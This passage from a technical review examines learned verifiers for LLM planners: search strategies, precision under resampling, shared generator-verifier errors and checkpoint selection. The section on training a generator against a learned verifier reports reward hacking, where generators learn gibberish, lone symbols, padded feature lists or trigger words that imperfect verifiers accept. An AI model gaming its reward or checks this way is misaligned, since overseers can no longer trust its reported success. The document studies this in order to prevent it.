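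Beam search had an advantage in this comparison because it wrote eight candidate steps for each one it kept, but it lost because it discarded the wrong partial solutions. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier's ranking had at some point eliminated every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Independent sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't discard partial solutions. Beam search had the problem less often when it chose partial solutions partly at random, so that low-scoring ones had some chance of being kept. Finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result also helped, which supports the slow completion step in Chen and colleagues' tree search.

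Whether this matters depends on how the system chooses its final answer. If it must return one answer and has only the learned verifier to choose it, extra correct solutions may go unused. An exact checker, such as VAL for formal plans, can identify any correct solution among the samples. With such a checker and a large sampling budget, it may be better to have the generator write complete plans without the learned verifier. This fits the earlier result that GPT-4 did better with 25 independent attempts and a sound checker than with most forms of feedback, although Yu and colleagues tested only mathematics.

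Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared ways of using a process reward model on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Re-ranking eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7% for the single answer returned. Beam search reached 71.9% and a more elaborate tree search 71.2%, and both generated much more text. Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution gave only 46.0%. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the generator was not the main limit. The model's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, so a search that relies on early scores uses the verifier where it is less reliable.

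Other results favour using more computation for verification. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) studies agents that answer questions by searching for information. For one model, raising the number of attempts from eight to 32 and taking a majority vote increased accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%, but required about 560 extra tool calls. Adding a verifier improved accuracy with fewer extra calls. The verifier was itself an agent that used tools, and checking a proposed answer with a search is often much easier than finding it. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer. It cites gains of 10% to 40% in such cases, but these are relative to greedy generation, a much weaker baseline than re-ranking.

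The best way to use a verifier also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar analysed an agent that repairs software, with a language model judging each repair. With one attempt per task, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one worked better with four or more.

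## When a verifier removes errors and when it moves them

A verifier removes an error when a problem that would have ended in an invalid plan ends in a valid one. It only moves the error if the system abstains instead, either because the generator never wrote a valid plan or because the verifier rejected one, or if the verifier accepts a plan with a fault it doesn't check, such as legal steps that don't lead directly to the goal. In Arora and Kambhampati's Blocksworld test, the share of problems ending in illegal plans fell by 47.5 percentage points, of which 28 became solutions and 19.5 became abstentions.

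With only one attempt per problem, a verifier used as a filter can withhold plans but not replace them. Removing an error requires another attempt that produces a correct plan, so it depends on the generator as much as on the verifier.

### How far to trust an accepted plan

Let p be the share of generated plans that are valid, t the share of valid plans that the verifier accepts, and f the share of invalid plans that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Out of all generated plans, a share p·t are valid and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·f are invalid and accepted. So:

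precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid plans (t = 0.9) and 5% of invalid ones (f = 0.05). Even with these rates fixed, its precision depends on how many of the generator's plans are valid. If 40% are valid, precision is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.03), or about 92%. If only 5% are valid, precision is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%, so an accepted plan is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

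Resampling doesn't help with this. If p, t and f stay the same at every attempt on a problem, a plan that passes on the twentieth attempt is exactly as likely to be valid as one that passes on the first. More attempts turn abstentions into answers, but the mix of right and wrong answers stays the same. These are the outcomes after up to 25 attempts with the same verifier:

| Share of generated plans that are valid | Valid plan returned | Invalid plan returned | No plan |
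|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 8% | almost never |
| 5% | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 72% | 28% |

The 72% is 1 − 0.95^25. The generator can't solve the problem at all, yet the system usually returns a plan for it.

False positives also reduce the number of problems solved, because the search ends when the verifier accepts a wrong plan. If f were zero and t still 0.9, the system would solve 68% of the problems in the middle row instead of 44%, and abstain on the rest.

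The table assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong plan on one problem in twenty and no wrong plans on the others, its average false-positive rate is still 5%, but only 5% of the unsolvable problems end in a wrong plan. No spread of the same average rate across problems could give a figure above 72%. Real verifiers probably fall between these two cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

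Iyengar allows the false-positive rate, f, to differ between tasks and proves that, compared with a verifier that has the same t but no false positives, the share of tasks solved falls by at most the number of attempts times the average f. With two attempts and an average of 5%, the limit is ten percentage points. With 25 attempts at the same average, it is above 100% and is therefore uninformative.

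Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, simulated noisy verifiers by adding random errors to an exact check of a small Llama model's answers. On 500 multiple-choice exam questions, the model was right 46.5% of the time on one attempt. With an average budget of five attempts per question, it solved:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
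| 0% | 0% | 87.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 83.5% |
| 8% | 15% | 75.0% |
| 25% | 5% | 63.1% |

In the last row, the result had already stopped improving at three attempts per question. By then the verifier had accepted an answer to every question, which left none to retry, so the 36.9% of questions not answered correctly must have ended with an accepted wrong answer. Even this poor verifier removed some errors, since 53.5% of the answers would have been wrong without it.

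### Why late acceptances are worse

The value of p varies across problems. Easy problems soon get an accepted plan and drop out, leaving the hard ones, where p is low. A plan accepted on the tenth attempt is therefore less likely to be correct than one accepted on the first, even though precision on each problem stays the same.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect in short Python programs. They used two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which each have an original set of tests and a much more thorough extended set. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests were used to find which accepted programs were wrong. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, and every model wrote at least 50 per MBPP task.

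Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those the tests accepted. For some models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of retries could make them as accurate as one GPT-4o attempt. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. But the precision formula already predicts much of this pattern. A weaker model has a lower p, so more of its accepted programs would be wrong even if the tests caught the same share of every model's mistakes.

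They also fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values imply the following:

| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted program | Precision of programs accepted at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
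| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt is no longer worth making, even if computing is free. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, an attempt is worth making only when precision exceeds 91%, and even the first attempt falls short of that.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the best number of attempts directly. When the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was four times the value of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. Across the whole study, it was often below ten. It was much higher for some models when the penalty was small, and they found no obvious reason for the difference between models.

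All of this evidence comes from code. The arithmetic applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, including one for plans, but the best number of attempts does not carry over because it depends on the particular tests and on how hard the tasks are. The tests in this experiment never rejected a correct program, whereas a learned plan verifier will reject some good plans and abstain more often.

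The finding about weaker models may not carry over fully either. A bad plan from a weak generator often contains several illegal actions, so a verifier that checks each step has several chances to catch one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support for this from difficult mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in solutions by the other two.

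That would mean f rises as generators improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Suppose t is 0.9 in both cases, and the weak generator is right 40% of the time and the strong one 70%. Precision is then 65% for the weak generator and 72% for the strong one, so the verifier adds 25 points to the weak generator's accuracy but only two to the strong one's.

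Differences in problem difficulty also affect how best to spend a fixed number of attempts. Meir and colleagues prove that the chance of an attempt being both correct and accepted falls with each retry, as long as the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1. A failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard, so it is better to try every problem once before retrying any of them than to stay with one until an answer passes. In the simulation with 8% false positives and 15% false negatives, with a budget averaging one attempt per question, trying every question once solved 39.5% of them, while staying with each until an answer passed solved 18.8%. The order of attempts changes which problems get solved within the budget but doesn't make the verifier more accurate.

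### Rejecting a good plan one step at a time

When a verifier checks each step of a plan, as in Arora and Kambhampati's system, even rare wrongful rejections can add up. If the verifier rejects 1% of legal actions, independently at each step, a valid 40-action plan passes only 67% of the time (0.99^40). To pass 90% of such plans, it could reject only about one legal action in 380.

Wrongly rejecting legal steps doesn't necessarily lower precision, because an illegal plan's legal steps must also pass the verifier, so its chance of acceptance falls by about the same proportion. Most of the harm is that the system abstains more often. If the wrongful rejections are random, about 50% more attempts can make up for them. The filter also favours shorter plans, which is usually an advantage.

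Retries don't help if the verifier always rejects a legal action that the plan needs. In the four-block task, every solution has to start by unstacking b1 from b4, so a verifier that always rejected this action would leave the problem unsolved after any number of attempts.

### When the generator and verifier make the same mistakes

A verifier that starts as a copy of the generator, like the better one in Arora and Kambhampati's experiment, may miss the errors that the generator tends to make. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 language models as solvers and as verifiers on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku. They measured how much more often the accepted answers were correct than the solver's answers overall. For the strongest reasoning models, this gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from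 a different family of models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own written solutions were more like the solver's.

Gains were larger on logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. This is encouraging for formal plans, but less so for everyday plans, which depend on much unwritten knowledge.

A verifier might accept a strong model's wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, or because those answers are convincing to every verifier. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. Six models judged wrong answers from all six to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each answer. The study adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were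 still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the verifier's own. A verifier that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

Feeding the verdicts back to the generator for five rounds corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that started out wrong, depending on the dataset. Between 67% and 96% ended up wrong and accepted. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

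In both studies the researchers only prompted the models to check answers. Training on labelled errors might break the link. Blocksworld offers faint evidence of this, because the verifier fine-tuned from the generator let through fewer illegal plans than the one fine-tuned from plain GPT-2. But the first verifier's negative examples were random actions, not the generator's own mistakes, so training may not have removed mistakes the two models shared. Researchers could test this by having several trained verifiers judge invalid plans from several generators, as Jin and colleagues did with image questions. VAL could supply the labels.

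### Training a generator against a learned verifier

So far the generator has stayed fixed. If training rewards it for any plan the verifier accepts, it will learn to write plans that pass but may not be valid.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, show how badly this can go in mathematics. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether an answer matches the reference when a rule-based checker finds no match. Fine-tuning raised its precision on such cases from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. They then used it to reward a seven-billion-parameter generator during training.

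After about 450 rounds, the reward rose sharply, and accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, later collapsed. The generator had learned to write a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. The best saved version of the generator averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a generator trained with the same verifier before fine-tuning and 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone. Fine-tuning had made the verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worse for training the generator.

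Another fine-tuned verifier gives its verdict directly instead of writing out its reasoning first, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Brahman and colleagues' verifier for household plans also outputs its score directly, which is a point in its favour. But its task is harder, because it has no reference answer to compare with.

The generator can also exploit what the verifier doesn't check. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a generator had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the relevant features of the request. A program could compute the exact answer. One of the imperfect verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The generator learned to cite about eight features when three were enough.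 Its score from the verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The damage varied in size across ten repeat runs but was always in the same direction.

A plan generator trained against a verifier that checks only legality could score well even more simply, by repeatedly picking up a block and putting it down again. Every action would be legal, but the plan would not reach the goal, so training would have replaced precondition errors with goal errors.

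Arunkumar and colleagues also found that some imperfect verifiers did no harm, including a language model used as a judge. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the generator can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the verifier errs. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down. In one experiment they review, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another such trigger worked only half the time, the generator didn't exploit it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that exploitation grows when the same shortcut works on many problems. The shortcut of moving a block up and down would work on nearly all of them.

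Better verifiers help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training against a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. The generator's quality peaked early in training with the weak judge but was still improving at the end with the strong one, although the panel rejected some of the gains the strong judge credited.

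There is little direct evidence for plans. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents or long tasks. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, reports little work on how far a robot's policy can be optimised against a learned verifier. It discusses scoring the trained policy with verifiers not used in training.

Keeping a separate verifier also matters for filtering. If a generator has learned to pass the verifier nearly every time, t and f are both close to 1 and the formula gives a precision close to p, so filtering the finished plans with the same verifier would barely improve precision.

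### Telling removal from movement

To show whether a verifier removes errors or moves them, researchers need to report the shares of problems solved, answered wrongly and left without a plan, both with and without the verifier. Precision alone isn't enough, because in the earlier example with 5% valid plans, it is 49% after either one attempt or 25, but the system leaves 91% of problems without a plan after one attempt and 9% after 25.

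Both systems also need the same number of attempts. Otherwise the verifier may get credit for gains that came from extra attempts. A generator without a verifier still needs a way to choose among its attempts, such as a majority vote or a simple rule.

To find out why a system abstained, researchers can check whether any of the rejected plans were valid, using an exact checker where one exists and human judgments of a sample elsewhere. If some were valid, as when GPT-4 judged the disguised version of Blocksworld, a better verifier or a lower threshold would recover some solutions. If none were, only a better generator or more varied attempts will help.

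The final score has to come from something other than the verifier, and it should cover whatever the verifier doesn't check, such as the goal or the length of the plan. Comparing outcomes problem by problem is also useful, because a net gain of ten solved problems could mean ten more solved and none lost, or 30 more solved and 20 lost. Losses are a particular risk when the verifier guides repairs, as when the simpler network made GNN4Plan's tool plans worse.

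## What fine-tuning involves, and how the choice of checkpoint changes the result

How often a verifier accepts valid and invalid plans depends on choices its developers make during fine-tuning. They decide where the labels come from, which invalid examples to include and how many, whether to judge steps or whole plans, how long to train, which checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) to keep, and what score threshold to use for acceptance. Papers on plan verifiers usually describe the labels and examples in much more detail than the checkpoint and threshold, which can matter just as much.

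### Labels and invalid examples

Labels are most reliable where a program can produce them. Pisano and Navigli used a conventional planner that always finds an optimal plan. At each state on the way to the goal, their program scored several random actions, both legal and illegal, then took an optimal action to reach the next state. This produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems, or 67 per problem, although the average optimal plan has eight actions. They left out problems with very long plans, mainly because these are hard for verifiers to learn from.

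Chen and colleagues needed wrong database queries that resembled real mistakes, so they had a model write them. They split the training questions into two halves and used each half to obtain wrong queries for the other, because a model that had already seen the answers would probably have made too few mistakes.

The correct training examples were the dataset's reference queries, while the wrong ones came from a model, so a verifier could do well in training by telling the two styles apart. That skill is useless when the system runs, because the generator writes all the queries. Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics verifier avoided this problem because its correct and incorrect solutions came from the same generator.

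The share of invalid examples affects what a score means. Suppose that half the training examples are valid and that the scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. If a share p of the generator's plans is valid, the odds that a plan with a given score is valid are:

odds = score / (1 − score) × p / (1 − p)

When p is 20%, a score of 0.5 means a 20% chance that the plan is valid. The score must be 0.8 for an even chance and about 0.97 for a 90% chance.

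Some developers give rarer labels extra weight during training. Hao and colleagues did this for faulty steps and links, because most steps are correct even in the plans they damaged. Without the extra weight, a network could achieve high accuracy by calling every step correct.

### What the model learns to output

Pisano and Navigli insert a marker after every step and train the model to output a score at each marker, so a ten-step plan provides ten training signals. Chen and colleagues ask the model whether a whole query is correct and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Step scores help locate an error, but they require a label for every step.

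Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −log(score) for a valid example, and −log(1 − score) for an invalid one

A valid plan scored 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, one scored 0.4 adds 0.9, and one scored 0.01 adds 4.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the last two count equally against accuracy, but the loss is much higher for the more confident mistake.

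Both teams used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. With Pisano and Navigli's setting, a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns would require training 512,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Keeping many saved copies of the correction also takes little storage.

### How long to train

An epoch is one pass over the training data. Arora and Kambhampati trained their generator for 20 epochs but their verifier for one. Chen and colleagues also trained their verifiers for one epoch. Brahman and colleagues allowed up to ten epochs for household plans, with early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving.

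Fine-tuning for a single epoch complicates Arora and Kambhampati's comparison of starting points. The verifier that started from the generator's weights had already been through the Blocksworld data 20 times, while the one that started from plain GPT-2 presumably saw it once. More training might have closed some of the gap between them.

The head start could also have a drawback. Those 20 epochs included all the valid state-action pairs that the verifier would later train on, but not the invalid ones. The verifier might therefore score a familiar pair highly without checking any preconditions. The paper doesn't report the verifier's accuracy on new arrangements of blocks, which would show whether this happened.

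The closest evidence on how many epochs to train for comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. A second epoch improved accuracy in some configurations, and a third brought no strong benefit in any of them. One epoch is a reasonable default for a plan verifier, but a second may be worth trying.

### Saving and comparing checkpoints

Developers normally choose a checkpoint by scoring every saved copy on the validation set and keeping the best one, which they then test once on data that played no part in the choice. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) gives an example, though for a generator rather than a verifier. The researchers scored checkpoints every 25 training iterations on 150 development items and selected the best, from iteration 100, before running the final test on 945 other items.

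Papers on plan verifiers are often less clear about how the checkpoint was chosen. Arora and Kambhampati created a validation set of 6,000 walks but don't give a rule for choosing a checkpoint, and neither do Chen and colleagues. Pisano and Navigli report their learning rate and batch size but not the number of epochs or the selection rule. Readers can't tell whether each verifier was the last checkpoint saved or the best of several.

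Hao and colleagues held out 10% of their 3,000 training requests to choose settings and thresholds. They trained the small network that matches steps to tools until its loss on the training data stopped falling. This rule can detect that learning has stalled, but not whether the network has started to memorise its examples.

### Two checkpoints with almost the same accuracy

An invented example shows how selecting a checkpoint by accuracy can go wrong. Checkpoints A and B come from the same training run, and half the plans in the validation set are valid. A accepts 98% of the valid plans and 10% of the invalid ones, while B accepts 88% and 2%. A has the higher accuracy, 94% against 93%, so the usual procedure keeps A, even though it accepts five times as many invalid plans.

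Now suppose that only 20% of the generator's plans are valid, that this holds for every problem, and that the system can make up to 25 attempts:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the validation set | 94% | 93% |
| Accepted plans that are valid (precision) | 71% | 92% |
| Problems ending in a valid plan | 71% | 91% |
| Problems ending in an invalid plan | 29% | 8% |
| Problems ending with no plan | 0.03% | 0.5% |

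A returns more than three times as many invalid plans as B and solves fewer problems. B rejects more valid plans, but the generator can try again many times after a rejection, whereas accepting an invalid plan ends the search. Both systems nearly always return a plan, so you could not see the difference from their abstention rates.

This happens partly because the validation set contains too many valid plans. With the generator's mix of valid and invalid plans, accuracy would be 91.6% for A and 96% for B. In this example, B has the higher accuracy whenever fewer than 44% of the plans are valid.

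A better generator could reverse the choice. If 90% of its plans are valid and it has only one attempt, the system returns a valid plan for 88.2% of problems with A and 79.2% with B. It returns an invalid plan for 1% with A and 0.2% with B. A is then the better choice unless returning an invalid plan does more than about eleven times as much harm as returning a valid one does good.

### Matching the measure to the use

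For filtering, precision at a required acceptance rate is a better measure. Developers first decide what share of valid plans the verifier must accept, perhaps 85%. They adjust each checkpoint's threshold to reach that share, then compare the checkpoints' precision on the generator's own mix of plans. The required share can be lower when the system has many attempts.

Re-ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so the natural measure is how often the top-ranked plan is valid. Chen and colleagues report this along with three other measures. One is the mean reciprocal rank, which takes 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked correct query and averages it over the questions. Their results on Bird, for verifiers that saw only the query text, show how far the measures can disagree (in per cent):

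| | GPT-3.5, untuned | CodeLlama-13B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 64.3 | 62.1 |
| Macro F1 | 35.7 | 46.7 |
| Top-ranked query correct | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Final accuracy with re-ranking | 18.0 | 14.3 |

The tuned model scores 11 points higher than GPT-3.5 on macro F1, but GPT-3.5 solved 11 more of the 300 questions. F1 depends on a threshold that re-ranking doesn't use. The two models tie on the two measures that should best predict re-ranking performance. The final test used newly sampled queries, so some of the difference between the verifiers may be due to chance.

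The most direct measure is the number of validation problems that the whole system solves. Hao and colleagues use something close to this to set the score below which a plan goes to repair. They try a range of values, run the repairs, and keep the value that gives the most correct final plans. They use F1 to choose the cut-offs that mark a step or link as risky, because those cut-offs are meant to find errors.

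Running the whole system for every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. The plans must also vary in quality, since a verifier can't improve the result when all the candidates are equally good. *RewardBench 2* used a fairly weak generator for its tests of choosing the best of 16 answers because a stronger one gave a less informative signal. A plan verifier chosen using a weak generator may not be the best one for a stronger generator, whose mistakes are often harder to spot.

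*Variation in Verification* (2025) describes a way to choose between verifiers that takes fewer resources. It compares their balanced accuracy on a validation set, then reports the whole system's accuracy on a test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of valid answers accepted and the share of invalid answers rejected. On problems where GPT-4o clearly outscored a much smaller model, GPT-4o also helped the system more. On the hardest problems, the two scored similarly and GPT-4o added little. Balanced accuracy can therefore identify a much better verifier, but a small gap, such as the one point between A and B, doesn't mean that two verifiers are interchangeable.

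### Resetting the threshold

Much of the difference between A and B may come from the threshold. Suppose the scores of valid plans and of invalid plans follow bell curves with the same spread. If the developers raised A's threshold until it accepted 88% of valid plans, as B does, its false-positive rate would fall from 10% to about 1.5%. If 20% of plans were valid, its precision would be 93%, slightly better than B's. Choosing A would then have been fine, as long as someone reset the threshold afterwards.

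Real scores may not separate valid from invalid plans so neatly. If A scores some invalid plans as high as its best valid ones, a stricter threshold won't remove them. If A still accepted 6% of invalid plans at the new threshold, its precision would be only 79%, and B would be much better. Comparing the checkpoints at the same acceptance rate for valid plans would show whether this happens. The default threshold of 0.5 isn't necessarily right for either checkpoint.

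Brahman and colleagues filtered their generator's training data with three classifiers, each with its own threshold. They used precision-recall curves to choose thresholds of 0.65 for plans, 0.76 for conditions (such as having no toothpaste) and 0.82 for plans revised to meet a condition.

Their step verifier has no threshold, because the search uses the logarithm of its score. But they used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training it, and accuracy doesn't measure how confident a mistake is. The search can still choose a good step that scores 0.4, but it will almost never choose one that scores 0.01. Validation loss would have reflected this difference. They did use it to decide when to stop training the filtering classifiers, where only the side of the threshold a score fell on mattered in the end. Nobody knows whether swapping the two rules would have improved the plans.

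### Noise and luck

Every validation score is an estimate. With 500 examples and an accuracy of 94%, its standard error is:

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.011

This is about one percentage point, the same as the gap between A and B. Scoring both checkpoints on the same examples doesn't help much here, because the two must disagree on at least 9% of them. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. It would take about 3,600 examples for a one-point gap to be twice its standard error.

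The false-positive rates are much easier to tell apart. Of 250 invalid plans, checkpoint A accepts 25 and checkpoint B accepts five, a difference far too large to be chance. A validation set this size is too small to show which checkpoint is more accurate, but it can show which one accepts more invalid plans.

Some developers use much smaller sets. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a quick 19-item test for choosing checkpoints of a model that edits code. Scores ranged from 14 to 19 over the two final training runs, with large changes between nearby checkpoints. The released models had the top scores in their runs. Each run included a stretch of consecutive checkpoints that scored at least 18, which suggests that the models really were better during that stretch. But each item is worth more than five percentage points, so the test can't reliably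 pick the best checkpoint within it.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 94% and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of one point, the best score would average about 96%. Checkpoints from the same run share many mistakes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics. They repeatedly split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. Almost all of the apparent gain was luck, so the final test needs data that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

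They also compared selection rules in 60 of the mathematics runs, using about 310 validation examples and a separate test set:

| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Accuracy compared with the last checkpoint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | +0.01 points | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | +0.15 points | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 points | −1.37 to −0.09 |

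The second rule, which needs no labels, picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer across all the checkpoints. Neither this rule nor validation accuracy clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, although the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run were 3.5 points apart. In 12 further runs on commonsense questions, increasing the validation set from 32 to 1,024 examples improved the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by 0.87 points, but it still did not clearly beat the last one.

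Low validation loss was also a poor guide to task performance in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares ways of preparing training data for agents. The researchers tracked validation loss for three versions, and it was lowest near step 600 in each, but two of them completed the most tasks at the final step, 1,396. The researchers tested only four checkpoints of each version on the tasks because running the agent was expensive.

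These results come from generators and may not carry over to verifiers. A generator's loss measures how closely it reproduces the reference text, and a model can get worse at that while solving more problems. Loss should be a better guide for choosing a verifier's checkpoint, because it is computed on the verdicts themselves. The last checkpoint is still a useful baseline, since a selection rule that can't beat it isn't worth using.

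### Validation mistakes that the generator would not make

Even a large validation set is little help in choosing a checkpoint if its invalid plans are unlike the generator's. Suppose checkpoint C rejects 99% of random actions but only 70% of near misses, such as unstacking a block that has another on top of it, while checkpoint D rejects 97% of random actions and 90% of near misses. A validation set built from random actions favours C. But if most of the generator's illegal actions are near misses, C accepts about three times as many illegal actions as D. Arora and Kambhampati's method of making negatives would create this problem if they also used it to build the validation set.

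In the extreme case, a verifier can score well on a validation set by checking something irrelevant. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with 512 grade-school mathematics problems and 32 sampled answers to each. A verifier that checked only the format of an answer led to the right choice 21.3% of the time, about as often as with random verdicts (21.1%). If all the wrong answers in a validation set had been badly formatted, this verifier would have scored perfectly on it.

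Developers can fix this by building the validation set from the generator's own plans, which also gives it the right share of valid ones. VAL can label the plans where formal rules exist. Elsewhere people have to label them, but validation needs far fewer labels than training. Brahman and colleagues had crowdworkers label about 13,000 generated plans for their filtering classifiers, so labelling several hundred is realistic. Developers would need a new set after any large change to the generator.

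### The effect on plans is untested

No published study appears to have varied the rule for choosing a plan verifier's checkpoint and measured how the resulting plans change. The arithmetic shows that the effect could be large, but it doesn't show how often real checkpoints differ as much as A and B do.

Two results suggest that the choice of checkpoint could matter. In the experiment with 32 answers per problem, a perfect verifier led to the right answer 77.2% of the time. Flipping a random 10% of its verdicts reduced this to 53.1%, so a fairly small change in a verifier's error rate can have a large effect when it has many candidates to choose from. Arora and Kambhampati's two starting points are a closer comparison because the researchers measured the effect on plans. One verifier let through about twice as many illegal plans as the other. Checkpoints from a single run may differ less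 than these two verifiers did.

Researchers could test the effect in Blocksworld with few resources. They could save 20 checkpoints while training one verifier, then select one by accuracy, one by loss and one by precision at a fixed acceptance rate, with the last checkpoint as a baseline. They would run each of these checkpoints on the same problems, first with the default threshold and then with a threshold reset for that checkpoint, and check the plans with VAL to count how many were valid and invalid. They would count abstentions as well. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, because results could vary more between runs of the same recipe than between checkpoints within a run.

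## Does a trained verifier work on problems unlike its training data?

If a verifier needs new training for every domain, writing down the domain's rules by hand may be less work. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, wrote a checker for a simulated household robot in about 250 lines of Python. They listed the preconditions and effects of each robot action, such as finding, picking up, placing or opening an object. For example, the robot can pick up an object only if it has found the object and is holding nothing. The checker takes about 0.008 milliseconds per plan. Running it before execution raised the share of steps that succeeded in the simulator for every planner they tested, by up to 11 percentage points.

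These rules apply to the robot's actions rather than to particular chores, so one set covers many household tasks. A program can also learn such rules from logs of past attempts. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, rules learned this way scored 0.89 on held-out data. This weakens the argument that there are no rules to check everyday plans against, at least where plans use a fixed list of robot actions rather than open-ended English.

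When a program labels the training data, as it does for formal planning problems, someone must already have written the rules for those domains. VAL can already check plans there, so the trained verifier is useful mainly if it also works in domains where nobody has written the rules.

### Larger problems in the same domain

The mildest change from the training data is a bigger problem with the same rules. A verifier trained on problems with five blocks may later be used on problems with fifty, where most of the block names are new. Sarrof and colleagues prove results that cover this case as well as longer plans. They divide the input into a fixed vocabulary of actions and facts and a growing vocabulary of object names. A procedure that depends on a block being called b3 fails when the names change, but one that only checks whether two names match can work for any number of blocks. Under idealised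 conditions, transformers can learn such name-matching procedures in domains where counting is enough to check a plan, such as Blocksworld.

Each of these results covers a single domain. The verifier's input never includes the domain's rules, so it has to learn them from examples. Without examples from a new domain, it would have no source for that domain's rules.

### A planning domain kept out of training

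Pisano and Navigli trained a verifier on ten domains, including two versions of Blocksworld, a ferry, an elevator, the Tower of Hanoi and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and tested it on an eleventh, Rooms, which they had kept out of training. In Rooms, an agent has to turn off all the lights in a set of rooms, but each door breaks after the agent walks through it. An agent that leaves a room before turning off the light may be unable to return.

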